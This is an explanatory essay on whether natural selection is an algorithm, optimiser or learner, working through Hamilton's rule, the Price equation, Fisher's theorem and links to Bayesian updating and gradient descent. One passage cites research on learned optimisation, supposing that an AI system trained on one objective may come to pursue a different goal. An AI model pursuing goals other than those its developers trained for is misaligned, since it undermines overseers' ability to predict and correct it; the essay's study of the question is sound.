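# Evolution as an Algorithm: The Biases of Natural Selection and What They Suggest about Human Values and Trained AI

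## Natural selection, optimisation and inductive bias

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin argued for it at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. He wanted to show that even an organ as intricate as the eye could arise through many small inherited changes, without a designer. Writers in biology, philosophy and computer science have since described natural selection as an algorithm, a search procedure, an optimiser and a kind of learning. These descriptions differ in strength, so evidence for one need not support the others.

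### The conditions for natural selection

*The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives a short and much-cited statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals in a population must differ, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and there must be heredity. Lewontin at first described heredity as a correlation between the reproductive success of parents and that of their offspring, but he later required only that offspring resemble their parents in their traits. A case in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), shows the advantage of the later version. Suppose that tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation, and that height runs in families, but that in the next generation height doesn't affect reproductive success. The population has become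 taller even though reproductive success is not heritable.

Lewontin points out that the conditions do not require genes, because any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture, and that individuals need not compete for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the population. Molecules can also meet the conditions. Lewontin recounts test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with raw material and an enzyme that copies them. Occasional copying errors produced variants. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant variant took 2.0. In forty-one minutes the variant therefore doubles about twenty times and the ordinary type ten times, which is enough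 for a variant that starts as one strand in a thousand to become the majority. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the variant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

Taken as a strict definition, the three conditions fail in some cases. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that always split into exactly two offspring, one every day and the other every two days. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, but the faster type grows by a factor of 2 per day and the slower by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, so the faster type takes over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* adds the reverse problem that a population can meet the conditions and still not change, because selection itself holds several variants in balance. Godfrey-Smith advises reading such summaries partly as idealisations that are literally true of annual plants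 and many insects, whose generations do not overlap, and only indirectly true of most other life.

Mutation and recombination also shape what happens in real populations. Mutation, an error in copying DNA, supplies new variants. Recombination, the reshuffling of parental genes in sexual reproduction, combines existing variants in new ways, so two useful mutations that arose in different individuals can end up in one descendant. The biologist John Maynard Smith argued in The New York Review of Books that sex greatly accelerated evolution once it existed, but that it cannot have arisen for that reason, because selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits.

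The third process, genetic drift, is change through chance alone. In a finite population, some individuals leave more offspring than others merely because they were lucky, and their genes become more common. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) illustrates the difference between drift and selection with a comparison of tournaments in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. A knockout coin-tossing tournament with 1,024 entrants is certain to produce someone who has won ten tosses in a row, but there is no reason to expect that person to win the next one. In a tennis tournament, the better players tend to reach the late rounds and would tend to do so again. Most real contests mix luck and skill, as tennis on a bumpy court does. Drift matters most where populations are small and the differences between types are slight.

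### Fitness and inclusive fitness

In biology, fitness is the expected contribution of a type to the next generation, relative to other types. Suppose 10 per cent of an insect population with one generation a year carry a heritable trait. Carriers leave three surviving offspring on average and the rest leave two, so the population average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. The carriers' relative fitness is 3 / 2.1, or about 1.43, and if offspring take after their parents, the carriers' share rises from 10 to about 14.3 per cent in one generation. Because fitness is an expected value, averaged over what happens to insects of a type, it stays the same when one of them dies in a freak accident and leaves no offspring.

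Altruism is hard to explain if we count only an individual's own offspring. Long-tailed tits are small birds that often help to feed chicks that are not theirs. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that this help lowers the helper's survival. Why, then, has selection not removed it?

The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, answered that relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene can spread through the help its bearers give to kin. He used the term inclusive fitness for an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness. Only the difference the individual makes counts, so nephews who would have survived anyway add nothing. In the second part of his study, Hamilton noted that the same reasoning limits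 selfishness, since a gene that benefits its bearer may still fail to spread if it does serious harm to the bearer's relatives.

Hamilton's rule states the condition exactly. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, a review of the debate over these ideas, selection makes a trait more common if and only if

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the individual that acts, *b* the benefit to the one that receives, and *r* the relatedness between them. Full siblings have an *r* of 0.5 and first cousins one of 0.125. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own (*c* = 1) and its sister thereby raises three more than she otherwise would (*b* = 3). Then *rb* − *c* = 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and the helping spreads. If the same three chicks belong to a cousin, the sum is 0.125 × 3 − 1 = −0.625, and it does not. Help to a cousin pays only when it yields more than eight extra chicks, which is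 the arithmetic behind a remark that rumour, as The Conversation's *Origins of altruism* relates, attributes to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in a pub: he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

Whether Hamilton's rule always holds depends on how cost and benefit are defined. In its most general form, they are regression coefficients estimated from the whole population, and the rule covers every case of natural selection, even those with *r* = 0. *The inclusive fitness controversy* grants that there is room for dispute about what such an abstract result explains. Cost and benefit can also be defined by comparing what happened with what would have happened had the individual acted differently. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues that, under this definition, the rule can fail for some combinations of fitness effects and population structure. The original 1964 version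 nonetheless predicted outcomes accurately in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, which describes simulated robots whose genes interacted in ways that break most of the rule's usual simplifying assumptions.

### Evolution as an algorithm

Dennett describes an algorithm as a formal process with three features. First, it is substrate-neutral, so long division works in pencil, in ink or on a computer. Second, each step is mindless, simple enough for a machine to carry out. Third, it reliably yields a certain sort of result whenever it is run without error. An algorithm can also include random steps. Even in long division, one can guess a digit at random, then test and correct it.

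Dennett argues that one algorithmic process or another generated all life on Earth. Much of the thesis's appeal lies in substrate neutrality. Darwin had the mechanism of heredity wrong, but his argument survived the discovery of genes and then of DNA because it never depended on the details of that mechanism. However, the process guarantees only a tendency, and Dennett warns in particular against the idea that evolution is a procedure for producing human beings. A tournament must have a winner, but a different competitor could have won. He accepts the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that a rerun of life's history would almost certainly not produce our species again.

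The thesis is weaker than it may sound. Dennett concedes that one could treat any process as an algorithm, even surf sorting sand by grain size, but thinks the description is worthwhile wherever it explains something puzzling. In *Is Evolution Algorithmic?*, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski (2009) objects that opening a tin has all three of Dennett's features, yet a tin-opener is not a computer. He distinguishes the claim that computation can simulate evolution, which is probably true, from the claim that evolution itself carries out a computation, for which he finds little support. The weaker reading is enough to show that adaptation needs no intelligent supervision, which is Dennett's main purpose, but not to show how good the results are.

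### Search, objectives and gradient descent

The claim that evolution optimises goes further than the claim that it is an algorithm. A search procedure generates candidates from a space of possibilities and tests them. An objective is the quantity that an optimisation process is described as increasing, and a search optimises when it moves towards candidates that score higher on that quantity. Many algorithms do not optimise. Dennett's example is a knockout tournament in which the losers of the semi-finals play in the final. It runs as reliably as an ordinary tournament but does not find the best player.

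*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser more strictly still, as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Natural selection fits this definition badly. When programmers write an evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds and tests candidate solutions, they also write the function that scores each candidate. Miłkowski observes that nature contains no such function. Organisms live, die and reproduce, and biologists calculate fitness from the result. To call evolution an optimiser in a looser sense, one has to show that selection reliably increases some quantity, and biologists disagree about whether it does.

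Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is a much clearer case. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and an error function measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the method to finding low ground in the dark with a ball: let it roll a little, stop it, let it roll again. In symbols, each parameter θ changes at every step to

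θ − ε × (slope of the error at θ),

where ε, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Suppose there is one parameter and the error is (θ − 3)². Starting from θ = 0, the slope is −6, and with ε = 0.1 the parameter moves to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8, so the next step leads to 1.08, and further steps bring θ ever closer to 3, where the error is zero. If the steps are small enough, each one reduces the error. The method can still come to rest in a local minimum, a hollow that is lower than its immediate surroundings but not the lowest point overall.

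Calling natural selection a form of learning is a separate claim, because a learner has to extract from past cases something that works in new ones. Low error on the past cases does not establish that it has. As Hanada explains, a network could memorise its training examples and then fail on others, so researchers test it on data that they kept out of training. Maynard Smith, following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, calls trial-and-error learning an exact analogue of natural selection. Both involve trying variants and keeping what succeeds, but that similarity does not settle whether a lineage that selection has fitted to past conditions will cope with new ones.

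### Inductive bias

Past cases alone never dictate what to expect of new ones. Suppose a learner sees three data points: when *x* is 0, 1 and 2, *y* is also 0, 1 and 2. Each of these rules fits perfectly:

| Rule | Prediction for *x* = 3 |
|---|---|
| *y* = *x* | 3 |
| *y* = *x*³ − 3*x*² + 3*x* | 9 |
| *y* = *x* at the three points already seen, and 0 everywhere else | 0 |

The data give no reason to prefer one over another. Most people and many learning programs pick the straight line, but that preference comes from the learner. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution to another when both fit its data equally well. It may be a preference for simple formulas, a limit on which formulas the learner can express, or the order in which it tries them. This has practical consequences. Hanada mentions a set of dog photographs in which the huskies stand in snow, and a network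 trained on them may learn the misleading pattern that snow indicates a dog.

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, that any two search procedures that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective on a finite set of candidates. A procedure can therefore beat blind trial and error on some problems only by doing worse on others, and its success depends on how well its biases suit the problem.

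In natural selection, too, many different bodies and brains might have done equally well in a given environment, so fitness alone cannot explain why one of them evolved and the others did not. This raises the questions of what evolution tends to produce, apart from what is fittest, and what we can learn from those tendencies about the goals of evolved minds, especially human ones. Hubinger and colleagues offer an "evocative analogy" from human evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness, yet people seldom care how common their genes become. By the same reasoning, an AI system trained by gradient descent on one objective may come to pursue a different goal.

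## Whether natural selection maximises anything

Fitness is the obvious candidate for a quantity that natural selection reliably increases. The debate is about a population's mean absolute fitness, roughly the average number of surviving offspring per individual, because mean relative fitness is always 1 and so cannot increase. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes textbooks of ecology and animal behaviour that assume selection maximises fitness. Most population geneticists, who model how gene frequencies change, doubt that this assumption can be justified.

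### Wright's adaptive landscape

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright described selection using a landscape, a picture that still shapes the discussion. Each location stands for one possible genetic make-up of a population, and the height of the ground represents the population's mean fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak, though not necessarily the highest. A population on a low peak stays there because every route to a higher one first leads downhill. Gradient descent carries the same risk of getting stuck, though it moves downhill instead of uphill.

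Birch separates two claims. The first is that populations come to rest only at peaks of mean fitness. The second is that a population that has not come to rest moves towards higher mean fitness. Either could hold without the other. For example, a population might climb reliably but stop halfway up a slope. Both claims hold in models with a single gene, random mating and types that differ only in their chances of survival, provided that a type's fitness does not depend on how common it is, but neither is guaranteed without these assumptions.

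### How selection can lower mean fitness

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, provides a simple counterexample. Two individuals meet, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each receives 3. If both defect, each receives 1. A defector who meets a cooperator receives 5, and the cooperator receives nothing. Let these payoffs be numbers of offspring, let individuals meet at random, and let offspring behave as their parents did. The replicator equation then gives the next generation:

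new share = old share × (fitness of the type / mean fitness).

Start with 90 per cent cooperators. A cooperator's fitness is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and a defector's is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. The cooperators' new share is 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84 per cent, and with that share mean fitness is only about 2.82. The decline continues:

| Generation | Cooperators | Fitness of cooperators | Fitness of defectors | Mean fitness |
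|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

If *p* is the share of cooperators, mean fitness is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls whenever *p* falls. Defectors always have higher fitness than cooperators, by 1 + *p*, so *p* always falls. Eventually only defectors remain, and mean fitness is 1, the lowest possible for any mixture of the two types. Selection causes this decline without drift, mutation or environmental change.

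Trees may be a natural example of selection lowering mean fitness. A shrub that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and gains the water and nutrients that they no longer take up. Once all its neighbours have trunks, each plant spends energy on wood that it could have spent on fruit, and each may leave fewer offspring than the shrubs did. This selection is frequency-dependent, meaning that the fitness of a type depends on how common the types are. According to Birch, more than fifty years of work on such cases shows that mean fitness does not reliably increase and is rarely at a maximum at equilibrium. In some models the population even settles at a point of minimum fitness, then splits into two groups that evolve in different directions.

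The statistician P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that a population can fail to climb the adaptive landscape even when fitness does not depend on frequency. In his model, two genes jointly affect fitness. Mean fitness falls over time, and the population settles far from any peak. Moran concluded that the whole idea of an adaptive topography was mistaken, and later models by other geneticists strengthened his case.

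Recombination can lower mean fitness. Take a much simpler case than Moran's, and suppose each individual carries one copy of each of two genes. The variants A and B work well together, and so do *a* and *b*, but the combinations A*b* and *a*B halve an individual's fitness. A population that is half AB and half *ab* has a mean fitness of 1. If its members mate at random and the genes recombine freely, a quarter of their offspring have one of the bad combinations, and mean fitness drops to 0.875. A variant spreads if its present carriers do better than other individuals, regardless of which variants it will be combined with in their offspring.

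### The Price equation

In the prisoner's dilemma, the fitter type spreads in every generation and yet mean fitness falls. An equation that George Price published in 1970 helps to explain how both can be true. For any trait *z* that one can measure,

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

The left side is the change in the population's average *z* between generations. On the right, *w* is an individual's number of offspring and *w̄* is the population mean. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance of offspring number and trait, captures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring and negative if they leave fewer. The last term captures transmission. In it, Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E averages over all parents, weighting each by its number of offspring. This term is zero if offspring resemble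 their parents exactly.

To apply the equation to the prisoner's dilemma, let *z* be 1 for cooperators and 0 for defectors, so that the average of *z* is the cooperators' share. The covariance is 0.9 × 2.7 − 0.9 × 2.89 = −0.171. Dividing this by the average fitness, 2.89, gives −0.059. The transmission term is zero, so the share drops from 0.90 to 0.841, as before.

The Price equation holds in every population because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average, so it cannot show by itself that selection maximises anything. The biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to compare selection with learning algorithms, but describes its forms as "simply notational descriptions for change".

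### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher seemed to have shown that natural selection maximises fitness. Under his fundamental theorem of natural selection, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how widely individuals differ in fitness for genetic reasons. Since a variance is never negative, mean fitness should never fall. Fisher compared the result to the second law of thermodynamics. However, he also constructed an example in which mean fitness falls, and geneticists struggled for forty years to reconcile the two.

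Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, solved the puzzle by showing that the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. Each gene variant has an average effect, roughly the change in fitness that one would see on average after adding one copy of it to an individual picked at random. The additive genetic variance is the part of the variance that these effects explain when one simply adds them up. Now let gene frequencies change as selection changes them, but keep every average effect at its old value. The resulting partial change in mean fitness is what Fisher's theorem describes. For populations with separate generations, Birch writes it as

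partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness.

In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the average effects at their old values means leaving the two fitnesses at 2.7 and 4.6. Their variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.7)² = 0.325, and mean fitness is 2.89, so the theorem predicts a partial increase of 0.325 / 2.89 = 0.112. Combining the new shares, 84.1 and 15.9 per cent, with the old fitnesses does give a mean of 3.00. But both types now meet fewer cooperators and so do worse, which lowers mean fitness by 0.187. The total change is 0.112 − 0.187 = −0.075.

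Fisher attributed all changes in mean fitness to the environment, except the direct effect of changed gene frequencies. He counted interactions between genes as part of the environment, along with climate and other species, because a gene's surroundings include the other genes in the population. As Price put it, selection always acts to fit a species to the conditions of an instant earlier. What counts as fit changes with the conditions, so mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". Fisher had little interest in the total change in mean fitness. He measured fitness as a rate of population growth, which has to stay near zero in the long run, or the species would die out or overrun the earth.

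Birch thinks the partial change does not isolate what selection contributes. Selection changes gene frequencies, and the changed frequencies alter the average effects, so the loss of 0.187 is as much a result of selection as the gain of 0.112. Reading the theorem as a description of selection in a constant environment may not solve this problem. If other genes count as part of the environment, selection often cannot act without changing it, and in those cases the theorem has nothing to describe.

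Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, is more sympathetic to Fisher's approach. Fisher isolated selection much as a physicist can study gravity apart from the friction and obstacles that also affect a falling body's path. Frank sees no way to settle the disagreement and recommends understanding both views. Which view is right hardly matters to whether natural selection has an objective, because both sides accept that total mean fitness can fall.

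### Selection within the genome

The transmission term was zero in the prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't always. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of an individual's two copies of a gene an equal chance of entering any one egg or sperm. In meiotic drive, one copy enters more than half of them. Such a gene can spread even if it harms the organisms that carry it.

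Suppose individuals in a stable population leave two surviving offspring on average. An ordinary gene present in one copy reaches half of them, or one new copy per carrier. A driving gene might reduce its carriers' offspring by a fifth, to 1.6, but reach 90 per cent of them. That makes 1.44 new copies per carrier, so while the gene is rare it increases by 44 per cent per generation. In the Price equation, the covariance term is negative, because carriers have fewer offspring, but the transmission term is positive and larger.

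Some flowering plants show a related conflict. Mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply it with energy, have a few genes, which plants normally pass on through seeds but not pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen therefore doesn't reduce its own spread, and it spreads more if the plant makes more seeds instead. The plant's other genes, which normally pass through both seeds and pollen, can then pass only through seeds. No single quantity describes what selection favours in such a plant, because a change that helps one set of genes spread hinders another.

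### Organisms as maximising agents

Defenders of fitness maximisation can make their claim about individuals instead of populations. In the final state of the prisoner's dilemma, every defector does as well as it can given what the others do, because it gets 1 and would get 0 if it cooperated. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Researchers who study animal behaviour often reason in the same way. They ask which behaviour would be best for an animal trying to maximise its inclusive fitness, and then check whether real animals behave like that, without supposing that the animals have any such aim.

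The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give this practice a mathematical foundation in a project called Formal Darwinism. He links the Price equation to an optimisation programme of the kind economists use, which consists of a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise. The link relies on two concepts. There is scope for selection if the average of some heritable score, real or hypothetical, would change in the next generation. There is potential for positive selection if some possible phenotype would spread if it appeared. Grafen proves that both are absent if and only if every individual has the best phenotype available. If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for it. If some fall further short than others, each gene frequency changes by its covariance with the quantity to be maximised. In 2006 he extended the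 proofs to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as that quantity.

The proofs make the strong assumptions that there is no mutation or meiotic drive and that all individuals face the same problem. They also do not cover frequency-dependent selection. The philosopher Bourrat notes that this gap is awkward because adaptations and frequency-dependent selection are both common in nature. One proposed fix is to treat the population's current make-up as part of each individual's environment, though the best phenotype may then change from one generation to the next.

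Birch also objects that the absence of scope and potential for selection is not the same as a stable population. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have the best phenotype, since they resist malaria. People with two copies suffer from sickle-cell anaemia, and people with none lack the protection. The population settles at a stable mixture in which many individuals do not have the best phenotype, so there is still scope for selection. If everyone had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best phenotype and Grafen's conditions would hold. But with random mating, only half of the next generation would have one copy, while a quarter would have two and a quarter none.

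The proofs also don't show that populations move towards the best phenotype over time. Some populations cycle through types, as in rock, paper, scissors, with each type displacing the last and none being an overall improvement. The biologist Peter Hammerstein offers a more hopeful picture by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. It makes temporary stops that depend on genetic detail, but new mutations eventually move it on. Its final stop is a Nash equilibrium, though Birch points out that it gets there only if the environment stays the same for long enough and suitable mutations occur.

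### Okasha on agents

The philosopher Samir Okasha reaches a similar verdict in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Robert Wilson's review, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness, and thinks it has to rest on evidence about particular traits.

Okasha also distinguishes two ways of using the language of agency. Biologists can apply it to organisms, which are products of selection, as when they say that a cactus is trying to survive and that its spines are its strategy. Or they can apply it to selection itself. Walter Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, gives the popular example of "mother nature", who chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Okasha thinks the first use is often justified but the second often causes confusion. A cactus can be well designed for survival even if selection has no overall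 goal, and selection can operate for many generations without producing good design.

Even organisms qualify as agents only if they have what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that their traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, the organism's fitness. Meiotic drive and male sterility in plants violate this condition. Wilson objects that unity is a matter of degree, in organisms as in human minds, so the condition settles less than Okasha hopes. Gardner (2019) objects that Okasha judges the idea of agency by how well it describes organisms, when he should judge it by whether it leads to hypotheses that experiments can test. This is a fair defence of treating organisms as agents, but it does not support any claim about selection itself. Biologists can predict an animal's behaviour by treating it as a maximiser even if no general theorem guarantees that it is one.

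### Is fitness a target or a measure?

Another objection is that, even where mean fitness rises, it can be odd to say that selection is for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, and the gene variant for pale wings makes up 60 per cent of the copies of a gene for wing colour. She breeds from all 36 of the palest moths, 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. The moths that breed carry 90 per cent of the pale copies but only 65 per cent of the dark copies, so the pale variant's share rises to 67.5 per cent. The pale variant has the higher fitness, and mean fitness rises as it spreads. But the breeder is selecting for paleness, and the difference in fitness measures how strongly she does so. The arithmetic would be the same if birds determined which moths bred.

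*Concepts of fitness and selection* argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four definitions, including inclusive fitness. This explains why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

In nature, the favoured traits also keep changing. Pale peppered moths were the norm in England until factory soot blackened the cities and dark moths became harder for birds to see. When the air became cleaner, pale moths took over again. Some bacteria produce both a toxin and its antidote. While they are rare, the toxin kills their competitors. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin is a waste of energy, so selection removes it, and then removes the antidote for the same reason. A strain that produces both can then invade again. These reversals might suggest that selection has a succession of targets and no lasting objective.

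But these traits are not an arbitrary series. Dark moths spread in the sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better there, and pale moths would have spread if they had done so instead. The breeder's taste, by contrast, comes first, and she arranges the conditions of breeding so that pale moths have the higher fitness. A constant standard can also favour different things at different times. AlphaGo, a program that learned Go partly by playing against versions of itself, is rewarded for winning throughout training, but a tactic that helps it win early on might make it lose later, when its opponents have learned the defence. Similarly, one could describe selection as favouring a single conditional rule, such as growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. Some animals do follow such rules, but a rule that covered every possible environment would be far too complex for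 any organism to carry.

The reply seems right about causes. Favoured traits all help their bearers, or the genes behind them, to reproduce, and a list of colours and toxins leaves this out. But the reply establishes only a standard of comparison, not an objective. At any moment, selection favours whichever existing variant reproduces best. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors reproduce best in every generation, yet the population's total reproduction declines to a third of what cooperators alone would achieve. In Go, by contrast, a program that keeps getting better at beating its rivals may also be getting better at the game itself.

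### The senses of "optimiser" that survive

Natural selection is not an optimiser under the strictest definition, which requires an internal search guided by a represented objective. Nor does it always drive populations towards maximum mean fitness, though it does in simple cases and roughly does in many others. More generally, among heritable variants that exist together, those that leave more copies tend to become more common, even if they are genes whose spread harms the organism. Selection is an optimiser in this local and relative sense, which Fisher's theorem makes precise.

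The claim that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness is therefore defensible as an explanation of why many human traits spread. It does not imply that our ancestors' fitness rose steadily towards a maximum, or that people themselves seek fitness.

Selection can also produce traits that are close to the best that was feasible, and Birch suggests reasoning backwards from them. If selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, then a nearly optimal trait probably evolved under such conditions. Biologists can look for evidence of those conditions in how the species mated, how often useful mutations arose and how long its environment stayed the same.

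## Selection as Bayesian updating and as gradient ascent

Two equations that describe natural selection closely resemble equations from the theory of learning. The replicator equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. Lande's equation, which describes how a population's average traits change, resembles a step of gradient descent. If selection and learning share the same mathematics, results about one may apply to the other, but how many do depends on what the shared equations leave out.

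### The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule applies to a set of rival hypotheses. Each has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence arrives, and a likelihood, which is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. The probability of a hypothesis after the evidence, its posterior, is

posterior = prior × (likelihood / average likelihood),

where the average weights each hypothesis by its prior. To get the replicator equation, replace the prior with a type's share of the population, the likelihood with its fitness and the average likelihood with mean fitness.

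Suppose a drawer holds three kinds of bent coin. Half land heads 20 per cent of the time, three in ten land heads 40 per cent of the time, and two in ten land heads 80 per cent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. The average likelihood of heads is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.38, so the probability that the coin is of the first kind drops from 0.5 to 0.10 / 0.38, or 0.26. Now suppose a population has three types in the same shares, and each member leaves one, two or four offspring, depending on its type. Mean fitness is 1.9, so the first type's share drops from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1 / 1.9, which is also 0.26.

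| Prior, or share | Likelihood of heads | Fitness | Posterior, or new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.42 |

Each fitness is five times the corresponding likelihood, but dividing by the average fitness cancels this factor. A second toss that lands heads, or a second generation under the same conditions, changes the numbers to 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65.

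*Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) points out that a fact that is obvious in one field may be obscure in the other. For example, it is obvious that the likelihoods of two coin tosses multiply. Fitness likewise multiplies across generations, but it is less obvious that a type with lower average fitness can therefore take over. A plant that leaves 3 offspring in wet years and 0.5 in dry years averages 1.75, but over one year of each kind it multiplies by only 1.5. A plant that leaves 1.5 offspring every year multiplies by 2.25 over the same two years, so it takes over despite its lower average.

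The match is limited because a hypothesis about a coin gives the probability of heads before the toss, whereas an organism need not predict anything, and its fitness need not measure predictive accuracy. Rappeport and Nitzan build a link between fitness and accuracy into their model. Each type responds to a cue from the environment, and its fitness falls as its response gets further from the best one, much as the likelihood of a forecast falls as its error grows. They use this model to study how complex the successful types become.

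Fitness can also depend on how common each type is, whereas likelihoods do not depend on priors. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector's fitness depends on how many cooperators are left, but a coin's chance of landing heads stays the same when we become more confident about which kind of coin it is. When fitness changes in this way, the equation still describes each generation correctly, but theorems about where Bayesian learning ends up may not apply. Finally, Bayes' rule has no counterpart to mutation. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, just as selection alone cannot produce a type that is absent.

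### Multiplicative weights

Computer scientists use nearly the same formula in the multiplicative weights method. Suppose an investor has to decide every day which of several forecasters to follow. She gives each forecaster a weight, multiplies it after each day by a factor that grows with the forecaster's success, and trusts the forecasters in proportion to their weights.

Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani applied this method to sexual populations in 2014. They showed that, when differences in fitness are small, each gene behaves like such an investor. Its variants are the options, and a variant's payoff is its average fitness across the genetic combinations in which it occurs. Because all the genes in an organism share its fitness, they are in effect players in a coordination game.

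The method guarantees that in the long run the investor does almost as well as if she had followed the best single forecaster from the start. The three types above show why. Over two generations the population multiplies by 4.9, while the best type multiplies by 16. That type began as a fifth of the population, so its descendants alone amount to 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 times the original population, and the whole population must be at least that large. However many generations pass, the population's growth factor is at least a fifth of the best type's. The guarantee is useful to an investor who does not know at the start which forecaster to trust.

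The guarantee also holds in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is of little use there because it compares the population with defectors who face the same worsening conditions, not with a population that had kept its cooperators.

### Lande's equation

Many traits, such as the length of a beak, vary continuously, so biologists often follow averages instead of the shares of distinct types. The geneticist Russell Lande published the standard equation for this in 1979:

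Δ*z̄* = *Gβ*.

Here *z̄* lists the average value of each trait. The selection gradient, *β*, gives the slope of relative fitness on each trait with the other traits held constant. The genetic covariance matrix, *G*, describes how much each trait varies for heritable reasons and how strongly each pair of traits varies together.

Suppose that in a species of bird one extra millimetre of beak length raises relative fitness by 0.10, and one extra millimetre of beak depth lowers it by 0.06. Both traits have a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, because many of the genes that lengthen the beak also deepen it. The changes in one generation are

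length: 1 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (−0.06) = 0.052 mm

depth: 0.8 × 0.10 + 1 × (−0.06) = 0.020 mm.

Beaks become deeper even though selection favours shallower ones. Gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed, would multiply each slope by the same learning rate, so length would increase and depth would decrease. The birds' actual change still raises expected relative fitness, by 0.10 × 0.052 − 0.06 × 0.020 = 0.004, but it does not follow the steepest route. As in Fisher's theorem, this gain is only part of the change in mean fitness, which may still fall for other reasons.

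A programmer can keep the learning rate constant, but *G* changes as the population evolves. Frank notes that strong selection uses up variation in the favoured direction, because the better variants displace the rest. Further change then slows until mutation restores the variation.

### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank fits Lande's equation and a wide range of learning algorithms into one formula:

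Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*.

The symbol *θ* stands for whatever is changing, such as average traits or the parameters of a network. The force *f* is usually the slope of performance. The metric *M* stretches or shrinks the step in each direction. The bias *b* covers systematic changes that do not come from the current slope, and *ξ* is noise that averages zero. (Frank's bias is not the same as inductive bias, which may arise from any of the four terms.)

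| Term | Evolution | Newton's method | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force *f* | Slope of fitness on traits | Slope at the current point | Slope, usually from a sample of the data |
| Metric *M* | Covariance of traits | Inverse of the surface's curvature | Step size divided by the typical size of recent slopes |
| Bias *b* | Changes between parents and offspring, such as directional mutation | None | Momentum from past slopes |
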